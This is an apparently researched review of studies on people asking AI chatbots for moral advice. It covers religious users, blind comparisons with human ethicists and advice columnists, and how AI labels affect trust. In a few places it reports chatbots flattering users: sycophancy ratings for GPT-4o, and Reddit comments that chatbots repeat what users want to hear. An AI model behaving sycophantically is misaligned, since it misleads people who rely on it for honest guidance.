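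### Religious people and AI moral advice

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that religious people were more likely than others to ask a chatbot for moral advice, even though they have scripture and clergy to consult and religious leaders have warned against it. Its two preregistered studies included 695 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online panel, with 348 in March 2025 and 347 in September 2025. The researchers balanced the samples by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. More than half of each sample was Christian, and about a quarter of the first and 30% of the second were atheist or agnostic.

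Zheng and colleagues' main question was "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?", with answers from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). They used two measures of religiosity: how religious people considered themselves, and the average of how often they prayed and how often they attended services. Seeking moral advice from AI correlated with the first measure at 0.21 in the first study and 0.27 in the second, and with the second measure at 0.31 and 0.33.

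These correlations are modest. Religious behaviour accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people ask. In both studies, after adjustment for age, education, income, social status and politics, each extra point on the seven-point behaviour scale was associated with a score 0.3 points higher on the scale for asking AI. The paper does not report what share of Americans ever ask.

To find out why the two go together, the researchers used mediation analysis, which divides an association into possible routes. In the first study, each extra point of religious behaviour went with 0.256 of a point more general advice-seeking, which they measured as how often people sought moral advice from 13 sources that were neither AI nor religious. Among people with the same religious behaviour and the same scores on the other mediators, each extra point of general advice-seeking went with 0.882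 of a point more asking of AI. Multiplying the two gives 0.226, the size of this route. The other routes work the same way:

| Route from religious behaviour to asking AI | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General habit of seeking moral advice | 0.226 | 0.162 |
| Seeing AI as a trusted moral authority | 0.067 | 0.081 |
| Other mediators combined | −0.002 | 0.008 |
| Left unexplained | 0.026 | 0.106 |
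| Total | 0.317 | 0.357 |

The general habit accounts for about 71% of the association in the first study and 45% in the second. Perceived authority accounts for a little over a fifth in both. Religious participants also scored higher on deference to authority and were more inclined to see chatbots as humanlike, but neither trait made an independent difference once the model included the other mediators.

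The larger route has little to do with deference. Someone who asks a sister, a colleague and a chatbot about the same dilemma relies less on each of them, which is roughly what Sliwa would recommend on contested questions. Seeing AI as a "trusted authority" on morality is closer to deference, but the evidence for that route is weaker. In the second study, religious behaviour no longer clearly predicted perceived authority after adjusting for demographics (0.07, p = 0.178), and the mediation model used the unadjusted association.

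The evidence for a general habit of seeking advice has weaknesses too. Zheng and colleagues measured everything at one time, so they cannot show that religion causes the habit or that the habit causes people to ask AI. They also included the chatbot in the same list of sources they used to calculate general advice-seeking. Anyone who tends to choose high numbers on such lists would appear to ask every source more often, including chatbots.

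Religious people may also use AI more in general. Barna Group, which researches American Christianity, found that practising Christians use AI more often than most Americans, both at work and in private, according to Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI*. Zheng and colleagues did not adjust for overall AI use, so if the Barna finding holds for their participants, some of the association may reflect higher overall use rather than anything to do with morality.

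Zheng and colleagues think religious people consult AI in addition to their usual advisors. In the second study, the link between religious behaviour and how often people asked AI for moral advice was stronger among those with better access to other sources of such advice. That supports their view, but the pattern did not appear when they measured self-described religiosity instead of behaviour, or interest in AI advice instead of frequency, so it may be a chance result.

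### Using AI while worrying about it

*God or the Machine?* (2026) seems to contradict these findings. It reports two studies, one on anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and one on how far 411 religious Americans saw AI as a threat. Across the two studies, more religious people had more negative attitudes toward AI. The researchers suggest that social identity and moral unease about interfering with nature may help explain this.

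The two papers could both be right, because they measured different things. A person can fear what AI will do to society and still ask it about a quarrel with a neighbour. The American samples also differ. Zheng and colleagues compared believers with one another and with atheists and agnostics, while the second study in *God or the Machine?* compared only more and less religious believers.

Some tension remains, because Zheng and colleagues found that religious participants in their first study also thought AI was better at giving moral advice. But that belief could itself lead someone to fear AI, since a churchgoer who thinks chatbots give good moral advice has more reason to worry that they will replace the pastor.

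Barna's surveys suggest that many Christians use AI despite worrying about it. Among practising Christians, 48% trust AI to help them grow spiritually, according to Christianity Daily's *Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI for Spiritual Growth*. Yet 83% of practising Christians are concerned that AI could misinterpret scripture, compared with 74% of all US adults and 94% of Protestant pastors, according to Christianity Daily's *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds*. If the same practising Christians answered both questions, at least 31% of them hold both views. Christian Daily International's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* also describes majorities who worry about the technology and use it anyway.

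"Spiritual growth" is vaguer than moral advice and could mean only help with a Bible-reading plan. Practising Christians also want guidance from their pastors on using AI, but only about 12% of pastors feel equipped to give it. Those who ask a chatbot an ethical question may get an answer that leaves out religion, a tendency Axios covered in *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026).

### A survey of Latter-day Saints

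One survey did ask explicitly about ethical dilemmas. Leaders of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints have warned members about AI since at least 2024, and in August 2025 the apostle Gerrit W. Gong said it cannot provide "independent moral guidance". To find out whether members were heeding these warnings, researchers including Matthew Miles of BYU-Idaho and Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California surveyed 1,797 self-identified members across the United States in 2025 and 2026. The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘Mormon Land’: Should you confess your sins to A.I.?* (2026) features Miles and Cardon.

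The share of respondents who thought it appropriate to use AI to "receive advice on personal ethical dilemmas" rose from about a quarter in 2025 to 42% in 2026, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS leaders have warned against treating A.I. like God. Are members listening?* (2026). The share willing to discuss their "personal worthiness" with a chatbot rose from 17% to 29%. Over the same period, concern about the accuracy of AI's information fell by 13 percentage points and concern about bias fell by 11.

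The researchers sorted members into three groups. About a third, whom they called "Silicon Saints", had fully integrated AI into their religious lives. Around 45% used AI often but kept it within limits like those church leaders recommend, and about a quarter avoided it altogether. Nearly 60% of the Silicon Saints described themselves as very active in the church, compared with 49% of the middle group and 40% of those who avoided AI. This fits the American results of Zheng and colleagues and suggests that the warnings have had little effect on some of the most committed members.

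The figure rose from a quarter to 42% in one year, but the two samples were recruited differently. A polling firm collected responses in both years, and in 2025 BYU-Idaho students also ran a snowball survey, in which respondents pass the questionnaire on to people they know. Younger members are keener on AI, so if the students mostly reached other young people, their survey would have raised the 2025 figures, and the real increase would be smaller than it looks. If they reached unusually cautious members, the real increase would be larger.

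The question about ethical dilemmas also measured what members find appropriate, not whether they ask for such advice or follow it.

### What people write about it online

Reddit discussions show in more detail what people do with the advice. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) uses the latest 500 posts from each of 11 Reddit communities, along with their comments. Four of the communities were about AI companions, four were about particular religions, and the others covered mental health, spirituality and the future of technology. After removing irrelevant material, the researchers sorted 5,370 posts by theme.

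Huang and colleagues identify AI as a partner in moral reasoning as one of their themes. The phrase is their own, and the examples they quote support it only weakly. In one, somebody describes a grieving friend who talks to ChatGPT for hours every day and now skips their weekend visits to Buddhist centres. In another, a commenter warns that LLMs misstate Islamic rulings on what is permitted and sometimes invent quotations. The researchers also mention several comments saying that a conversation with AI helped people step back from their first emotional reaction and think more carefully about an ethical question. Those people would be attending to reasons, or at least looking for them, but the researchers do not show any of these conversations.

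Other posts look more like deference. One Christian wrote that they turned to ChatGPT more than to God when their prayers seemed to go unanswered, and that they were worried because the guidance helped. Another user came away from a long exchange with ChatGPT convinced that Islam contradicts itself, and felt that it was confirming their own conclusions. Several commenters objected that chatbots repeat what users want to hear, and most commenters in the Muslim and Christian communities were sceptical of ChatGPT as a source.

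Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who post on Reddit may not represent other AI users. People are more likely to post about an experience that delighted or alarmed them than about asking an everyday question, such as whether to keep a promise. The study therefore helps show the range of ways people use the advice, from thinking through a question to adopting an answer, but it doesn't measure how common each one is.

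## Blind ratings of advice from AI and from human ethicists

Ratings of AI advice can partly reflect opinions about AI, so many researchers use blind ratings, in which participants judge moral advice without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote it. Some studies then tell participants that an AI wrote some of the answers and ask them to guess which.

In most of these studies, people rated the AI's answers at least as highly as the human ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, and it is unclear how far the ratings measure moral quality.

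### Turing's test and its moral versions

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test that a computer passes if human judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. Fifty years later, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine's moral discourse from a human's. A machine could fail this test by being too good, because judges would spot a chatbot that explained a laptop seller's obligations far more carefully than most people would. Allen and colleagues therefore also suggested a comparative version, in which judges decide whose answers are morally better and the machine passes if its answers are at least as good as the human's.

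In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) gave the same participants modified forms of both tests. The AI answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the human answers came from 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course. The students explained in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired the best student answer for each act with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults, recruited to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, compared the answers in each pair on ten qualities.

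The typical participant favoured GPT-4 by 1.4 pairs out of ten, averaged over the ten qualities. For example, someone who preferred GPT-4 in four pairs, the student in three and neither in three would favour GPT-4 by one pair. The typical lead was three pairs for intelligence, two for rationality and one each for virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, with no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large (r = 0.64), but this statistic mainly reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, and most favoured it only slightly.

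Before the researchers mentioned AI, only seven participants suspected that a machine had written any of the answers. After being told, 80.1% of participants identified GPT-4's answer more than half the time. Averaged over the ten pairs, 71% of guesses were correct, with accuracy ranging from 58% for a case about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that its answers may have stood out because they seemed better, although 70% of participants mentioned word choice as a difference and 70% mentioned length.

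An AI can pass the comparative test without understanding morality. Aharoni and colleagues point out that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The task was also easier than giving advice, because GPT-4 only had to explain verdicts that most readers already accepted, such as that armed robbery is wrong.

### Advice columnists

In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's answers to real requests for advice with those of professional columnists. They took five questions at random from each of ten well-known columns, including *Dear Abby*, *Miss Manners* and *The Ethicist*, and put all 50 to GPT-4 on 14 June 2023. They recruited 404 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each person one question with both answers.

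Participants more often chose ChatGPT's answer than the columnist's as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and as better overall (p < 0.001 for each). But ChatGPT's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142, so participants may have preferred ChatGPT's for their length. Howe and colleagues repeated the survey with 401 people after telling ChatGPT to stay within the columnist's word count, which brought its average down to 143 words. The results held, and the test statistics imply that about 73% of participants thought ChatGPT's answer better and about 69% thought it more empathetic.

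Participants correctly identified the computer's answer 54% of the time in the first survey and 49% in the second, neither clearly different from chance. This may be because each saw only one pair, while Aharoni's participants went through ten pairs twice and had more opportunity to notice a recurring style. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found accuracy of 64% and 71% with two older GPT-3.5 models, closer to Aharoni's figure.

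Participants preferred ChatGPT's answers, but 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second said they would want a human to answer a dilemma of their own. Howe and colleagues never told them which answer ChatGPT had written, so they had no way of knowing that they had preferred ChatGPT's.

Most of the 50 questions were about manners, work, family and relationships. Many of these have a moral side, as the laptop case does, but only five came from a column devoted to ethics, *The Ethicist*. The study is therefore better evidence about advice on everyday dilemmas than about how ChatGPT compares with people who specialise in ethics.

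### The New York Times Ethicist

Two research teams have used *The Ethicist*, the New York Times column by New York University philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, as their standard of expert advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) ran the larger study. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they began with an easier comparison, in which 501 American adults rated moral explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other participants. The raters found the AI's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful.

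Dillion and colleagues then had 900 people rate advice from Appiah and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 50 dilemmas from the column. GPT-4o's advice scored higher on moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, with no significant difference in nuance. Participants in both studies often recognised the AI's text when asked.

GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage because some of the columns appeared before its training data ended, so that data could have included Appiah's answers to the same questions. The pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. The researchers also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that its answers would resemble his in style. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) first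 reported the pilot in a working paper, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*

In September and October 2023, 100 lay people from Prolific, 69 MBA students at the Wharton business school and 17 ethics experts evaluated the advice. The researchers had recruited 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), but one did not respond. Some participants in each group rated single pieces of advice from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful). Others saw both answers to a dilemma and chose the more useful one.

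On the seven-point scale, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, which is 0.08 of a standard deviation and could easily be chance. The data were precise enough to make it unlikely that Appiah's true lead was more than about a quarter of a point. When participants had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The two findings are compatible, because a forced choice counts even a slight preference as a win. Converting the study's regression estimates into percentages shows how much each group's result could have varied by chance:

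| Raters | Chose GPT-4's advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 59.6% | 53% to 67% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% | 34% to 75% |
| MBA students | 51.3% | 43% to 60% |
| All participants | 57% | 50% to 64% |

Only the lay people clearly preferred GPT-4, and they account for much of the overall result. In the team's larger main experiment, the blind group's preference was weaker, at 53.7%.

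Meincke called the experts "probably the gold standard" in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, and according to the paper, they judged the AI's advice to be as valuable as Appiah's. The evidence for this is weak. Only 11 experts chose between the two, and their result is compatible with a two-to-one preference for Appiah or a three-to-one preference for GPT-4. The other six used the rating scale. The experts thought well of the advice in general, rating it just under five out of seven on average. This shows that GPT-4's answers weren't obviously bad to people who think about ethics for a living, which was uncertain in 2023, but not that they were as good as Appiah's.

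### Length, wording and substance

The most common objection to blind ratings is that readers may mistake good writing for good moral judgment. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) makes this objection in response to the study by Aharoni and colleagues. Both papers were published in *Scientific Reports*.

The answers about the robbery show why the objection is plausible. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and taken a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the passer-by's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm. Both answers condemn the robbery because of what it did to the victim and what the money was for. GPT-4's answer sounds more like a textbook, but the two also differ in substance. The scenario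 doesn't say that the victim was hard-working, and the student's answer could suggest that robbing a lazy man would be less bad.

Aharoni and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in their original paper. They limited GPT-4's answers to 600 characters, and these averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. They chose not to match the lengths exactly because they wanted GPT-4's answers to stay close to what users see. They also doubted that style and content can be fully separated, since readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. That is a fair point about word choice, but it does not apply to length or fluency, which a writer can add without adding reasons. Aharoni and colleagues accepted that future studies should match these features more closely.

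Length alone probably does not explain the preference for AI advice, because Howe and colleagues equalised it and raters still strongly preferred ChatGPT's advice. Fluency is harder to rule out. Meincke and colleagues tried to equalise style by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, and the AI's lead was much smaller than in Howe's study. This may mean that ChatGPT's usual style produced most of its lead over the columnists in Howe's study, but the gap could also arise because the two studies used different dilemmas or because Appiah gives better advice than the average columnist.

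In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Terwiesch said that GPT-4 had read many of Appiah's earlier columns and "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". It may have picked up some of his ways of reasoning along with his phrasing. If so, the study partly compared Appiah with an imitation of Appiah, and the near-tie is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would advise the laptop seller in its own manner. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the substance of the advice from its delivery. Terwiesch also said that a persuasive advisor can convince people that its ethical advice is good, and that this power can be abused.

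GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which according to The Decoder could explain part of its higher ratings but not all of them. Some differences in wording are also differences in what the advice tells people to do. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared human and LLM advice about relationships by counting action-oriented phrases, such as "you can leave", and phrases that offered sympathy or validation, such as "that sounds really hard". Human advice contained about five action-oriented phrases for every phrase of sympathy or validation, while LLM advice contained about one for every four.

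A reader might rate the sympathetic answer higher because it is kinder or because it asks less of them. Neither reason would mean that the chatbot had better moral judgment. The laptop seller could find a chatbot's reply about competing loyalties warm and thoughtful and still not know whether to sell to the uncle. *Recognition Without Authorization* measured only the wording, so it can't show how much these reasons affect ratings.

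To test directly whether style explains the AI's lead, researchers could have an LLM rewrite the human answers in its own style, keeping their reasons and recommendations, and then ask new raters to compare them with the LLM's own answers. If the lead disappeared, style would be the likely cause, but if it survived, the AI's reasons would explain more of it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of rewriting for future research, having found that stylistic differences might have influenced the study's raters.

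### Stronger human competition

The result of a comparison also depends on who wrote the human answers. Aharoni's students were not ethicists and were writing a few sentences for a researcher, although choosing the best answer out of 68 helped them. Appiah is a much stronger comparison, but he is one philosopher with his own views and style, and a reader who prefers GPT-4's advice to his might prefer another ethicist's to both. He also writes to interest newspaper readers, and might give a friend different advice.

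Kilov and colleagues used more varied human authors and asked raters about separate parts of moral reasoning, such as spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, and noticing what further information would help. In their first experiment, 590 people compared answers that lay people and six models from 2024 and early 2025 gave to 12 published cases. All six models matched or beat the lay people on every part. GPT-4o had the largest lead, in spotting relevant features, but even there its answer would beat a lay one only about 58% of the time.

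The models may have seen those cases in training. The cases also left out most irrelevant details and used words like "steal" or "lie", which make the moral problem easy to spot. In a real request for advice, the laptop seller might mention the laptop's colour, a cousin's wedding and the website's fees before getting to the promise. For their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases that used less loaded language and buried the relevant details among irrelevant ones. They also recruited 12 professional moral philosophers to respond to the cases alongside lay people and the same six models.

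The models' general advantage disappeared. When 586 new raters judged the answers, three of the six models were significantly worse than lay people at spotting the relevant features, and none was significantly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its answer would beat the lay answer about 41% of the time. The models and lay people were about equal at giving reasons and reaching clear conclusions. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception to the decline, since it was better than lay people at noticing missing information.

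These results suggest that blind ratings on neatly written dilemmas overstate how well a chatbot would handle a user's own account of a problem. They do not show that current models have the same weakness, because the six models are old by the standards of late 2026 and later models could well be better at spotting a relevant detail in a cluttered story.

### Whether raters recognise good advice

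The philosophers in the second experiment did no better than lay people on any of the five parts of moral reasoning. Kilov and colleagues had predicted that they would do better. Training in moral philosophy may not make people better at everyday moral problems, or it may do so in ways that lay raters can't see. If lay raters can't see the difference, their ratings can't show that an AI matches an ethicist, because the same raters would also fail to notice what the AI was missing.

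The raters did not agree very strongly with one another. In the second experiment, an average of 73% of them sided with the majority on each comparison. With eight or nine raters per comparison, that figure would average about 64% even if everyone chose at random. Kilov and colleagues confirmed that the agreement was better than chance, so the ratings contain some information, but also a good deal of noise.

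Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI, made a similar objection to the *Ethicist* studies in Scientific American. Appiah thinks about a dilemma at length, while an online worker may read his answer quickly and reject it without seeing the point. Marcus considers it wrongheaded to assume that the average of many casual judgments is more reliable than Appiah's own. Ratings of usefulness can still be informative, even when ratings of moral correctness are not. Most people who write to a columnist are lay people too, and even correct advice is less useful to them if they cannot see its point.

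*Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, another Scientific American article, adds that people follow advisors who seem expert, whether or not they are, and that real experts do not always advise well. In experiments with a word-search game, people advised by top scorers did no better than people advised by low scorers. These points weaken both the case for trusting ratings and the assumption that Appiah's advice must be better than a chatbot's because he knows more moral philosophy.

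Raters may also favour answers they already agree with. Aharoni's participants agreed more with GPT-4 than with the students, which could have led them to rate it as more trustworthy. An advisor that repeats common opinion could therefore outscore a wiser one. Maier, who co-authored a study of biases in models' moral advice, told PsyPost that a model's advice is not sounder just because people rate it slightly above an expert ethicist's.

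Using expert raters, as studies of psychological advice have done, would address some of these objections. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians compared GPT-4's answers with those of experts in a Swedish newspaper's advice column, without knowing which were which. They judged GPT-4's advice comparable to the experts' or even better, and could not reliably identify it. Clinicians can check advice against research on what helps patients, but moral philosophers might disagree about a hard dilemma for good reasons. Philosophers' ratings would be most useful for catching errors that lay people miss, such as an argument that would also support an absurd conclusion, or an important consideration the advisor left out.

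### Newer models

The closest tests of newer models involve tasks other than ordinary moral advice. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared people and three models at inventing a third option for someone who faces two bad ones. For example, the laptop seller might offer the uncle the laptop for $250. Across 100 cases, compromises written by people won 29% of their pairings with the models' versions, and human-written attempts to reframe the dilemma won 24%, where 50% would have been parity. People came closest on the feasibility of their reframed options, where they won 43%. These gaps are much larger than the one between GPT-4 and Appiah, but inventing options is a different skill from judging between them, and Appiah did not write the human options in this study.

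*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and the older GPT-4o on 50 requests for advice on well-being that people had posted on Reddit. In more than 1,200 evaluations, expert raters scored both models' answers above Reddit's most popular replies on every measure. The raters suspected AI authorship far more often when an AI had written the answer, but they still preferred the AI answers.

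The raters scored GPT-4o slightly better than GPT-5 on almost every measure, although GPT-5 is the more capable model. The exception was sycophancy, where they rated GPT-4o worse, so they may have slightly preferred the advice of the more sycophantic model.

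## What changes when people know the advisor is an AI

Chatbot users know that a machine is answering them, unlike participants who rate advice without knowing its source. To measure the effect of this knowledge, researchers vary the source label, meaning what they tell participants, truthfully or not, about who wrote the advice. An AI label usually lowers people's trust in moral advice, but the size of the drop depends on what the researchers ask and which human the AI is compared with.

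### Moral decisions and moral advice

Psychologists documented objections to machines making moral decisions before ChatGPT was released. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, mostly studied attitudes to machines that make the decision themselves, but one of their nine studies tested whether people would find a machine more acceptable if it only advised. According to the summary in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), people disliked machines making morally relevant decisions in transport, parole and healthcare, seemingly because they thought machines have no inner experience.

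A prisoner cannot overrule an algorithm that denies parole, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice about selling a laptop can ignore it and remains responsible for what happens to the laptop. A person could therefore object strongly to a parole algorithm and still ask ChatGPT for advice about an uncle. Chatbots also give reasons that a reader can inspect. Meincke and colleagues point out that earlier experiments on algorithm aversion mostly described hypothetical advice or gave participants a recommendation without an understandable rationale.

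Even a small change in an AI's role affects how people feel about it. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) compared AI that makes moral decisions with AI that checks compliance with moral standards. In one of its studies, with 302 participants, the average preference for AI was 47 for checking and 34 for deciding, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Participants who considered checking were more likely than those who considered deciding to explain their view by saying that AI has no ulterior motives (35% against 18%), and less likely to say that moral situations need a human because they are emotional, subjective or complex (33% against 52%).

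Like a checker, an advisor has no power over the outcome, but it has to weigh one consideration against another, as a decision-maker does. Results about how people respond to machine decisions are therefore a weak guide to how they will treat machine advice.

### Choosing an advisor and choosing an answer

In their main experiment, which Knowledge at Wharton describes, Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 participants to three groups. The experiment used the same 20 dilemmas as their pilot, with answers by Appiah and GPT-4. Each participant considered five dilemmas from the point of view of the reader who had written to the column. The researchers preregistered the experiment and collected the data after September 2024.

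| Group | What participants saw | What they chose | Choices in favour of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 219 people | The dilemma only | Whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| 211 people | The dilemma and both answers, with true labels | Which answer was more useful to the reader | 46.8% |
| 212 people | The dilemma and both answers, without labels | Which answer was more useful to the reader | 53.7% |

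Meincke and colleagues designed the first comparison to test whether people warm to AI advice once they see how good it is. The figure rose from 27.4% to 46.8%, but one group was asked whom they would ask for advice and the other which text was more useful. The researchers acknowledge that this difference could explain some of the rise, so it is unclear how much of the 19-point increase came from reading the advice. The laptop seller, for example, might find ChatGPT's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a person, who might know the uncle or share some of the blame if things go badly.

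Reading the answers probably had some effect, because in four of the 20 dilemmas participants favoured the AI less after seeing its answer. These were less emotional cases, such as whether to move somebody's unattended beach gear, in which Appiah gave clear instructions and GPT-4 was more abstract. The wording of the question changed in the same way for all 20 dilemmas, so that alone would not obviously explain why these four differed. But the researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards, and four dilemmas are too few to establish the cause.

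The difference between the second and third groups is much better evidence about labels, because both groups read the same texts and answered the same question. The labels therefore explain the drop from 53.7% to 46.8%. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 percentage points. Because of a programming error, participants did not see the planned attention checks, which may have made the data noisier and the measured effect smaller.

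Participants in these two groups also rated each answer's usefulness out of seven. The paper's regression estimates imply these averages:

| Answer | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's | 4.90 | 5.05 |
| Appiah's | 5.18 | 4.94 |

Labelling the advisors lowered the AI's rating by 0.15 points, which could be chance, and raised Appiah's by 0.24. The apparent aversion to an algorithm may therefore be at least partly respect for a human expert. If so, labels might disadvantage the AI less in a comparison with a friend or a stranger, which this experiment did not include.

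### The same words from a human and an AI

Myers and Everett removed another difference by giving human and AI advisors the same words. The main comparison comes from the first two of their four studies, which had 1,008 and 1,030 participants in Britain. Participants read a dilemma, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find people hiding in a cellar. They gave their own judgment, then read a recommendation with a one-sentence justification. Half saw only human advisors, described as experts with extensive training, and the other half saw only AI advisors.

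Participants trusted the AI less in both studies. The test statistics imply a moderate gap of about 0.4 standard deviations in people's average ratings. Ratings of the AI still tended to be above the midpoint of the scale, so most participants did not reject it outright. Participants were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues.

The participants rated the advisor's trustworthiness in a single question. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. Someone could give a low rating because they expect the AI to make mistakes or because they think it doesn't care who gets hurt. People who explain their distrust often mention morality. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making,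 one participant wrote of a robot advisor, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others agreed with the robot's advice but refused to credit its moral reasoning, and gave their own reasons for following it.

Some of the distrust extends to people who take the advice. Myers and Everett found that participants would blame someone more for following an AI advisor than for following a human one, even though the advice was identical. A similar penalty applies to personal messages. The University of Michigan describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Americans judged messages such as an emailed apology. Those who knew that AI had written the messages more often thought the sender lazy or insincere. A seller who has a chatbot write to the uncle could lose some of the uncle's goodwill, even if the message is kind and the decision is right.

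### Utilitarian advice

Myers and Everett also varied what the advisors recommended. In the first study, people trusted utilitarian advisors less when the victim's death was the means of saving the others, as in the footbridge case, and more when it was a side effect, as in the switch case. Most of this difference reflected participants' own views, since 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect cases and only 42% in the others. But people who agreed equally with the advice still trusted utilitarian advisors less in both kinds of case.

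The second study added dilemmas about helping strangers. In one, a woman has planned a week of building houses for a charity when her mother becomes lonely while stuck at home after an operation. The utilitarian advisor said to build the houses because that would make more people happy. Participants also trusted this advisor less, but mainly because they disagreed with the advice. Only 22% chose the utilitarian option in such cases. When the advice was to kill someone for the greater good, some distrust remained after adjusting for disagreement, and it was stronger towards human advisors than AI ones. Myers and Everett suggest AI might therefore be useful for raising uncomfortable options that a human advisor would hesitate to mention.

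One reason for the milder reaction may be that people expect AI to be utilitarian. Participants in the second study were more surprised when it wasn't. To test this expectation without labels, Myers and Everett showed 377 people four unnamed advisors, at least one of which was supposedly an AI. The advisors considered three versions of a case in which someone must kill a colleague at random to stop a bomb from killing everybody else:

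- One advisor always recommended the killing.
- Another always rejected it.
- A third rejected it to save five people but recommended it to save about 1,000.
- The last changed its answer only when the person who had to decide was a woman instead of a man.

When asked which of four advisors was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% of participants picked the one that always recommended killing, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The advisor that always rejected killing was the most common choice for the human, at 38.2%. Participants also trusted it most, although Myers and Everett had predicted that they would most trust the advisor that took the number of lives into account. They least trusted the advisor that reacted to the person's sex, which suggests that they dislike arbitrary changes of mind even more than consistent utilitarianism.

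An earlier version of the study, with 189 people, had no consistently utilitarian advisor, and participants thought the arbitrary advisor was most likely to be an AI. People may therefore hold two stereotypes of AI moral judgment, one coldly utilitarian and the other erratic, and see the utilitarian one as more typical when both are present. The utilitarian stereotype did not fit the older GPT-3.5 models that Garcia and colleagues tested, which were no more utilitarian than human participants. One of the models was less utilitarian than humans in footbridge-type dilemmas.

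### Good advice as a fluke

In the first two studies, Myers and Everett asked people whether they expected to agree with a human or AI advisor on a different moral problem. The more participants had agreed with a human advisor, the more future agreement they expected, but this did not hold for the AI. Myers and Everett take this to mean that people regard good advice from an AI as more likely to be a fluke than good advice from a human.

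If they are right, it would be hard for an AI advisor to build a reputation one answer at a time. The laptop seller might agree with the chatbot about the uncle and still see no reason to ask it about anything else. But the effect was small, and it was clearer in the second study than in the first. Participants also encountered each advisor only once, in writing, and one shared opinion about a baby in a cellar is little evidence of anyone's views on other subjects. A person who has agreed with the same chatbot 50 times has much more evidence for judging its advice.

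### Differences between countries

The 12-country experiment in *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* found that the preference for human advisors extends beyond Britain, and that it is particularly strong when the advice is utilitarian. Participants moved towards the AI's advice especially when it was deontological. The stronger preference for humans when advice is utilitarian is hard to reconcile with the second study by Myers and Everett, in which advisors who recommended killing lost more trust if they were human. It is therefore still unclear whether people judge an AI more or less harshly than a human for utilitarian advice.

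An average over 12 countries can also hide large differences between them. In an older comparison that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised in 2023, participants in India were more confident in the abilities of human experts, while participants from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, were more confident in those of AI. Indian participants also held an AI advisor, its programmer and its producer more responsible than OECD participants did. But neither group showed much preference between relying on advice from human experts and relying on advice from AI. Lower reported trust in AI advisors in a country therefore does not necessarily mean that people there take less of their advice.

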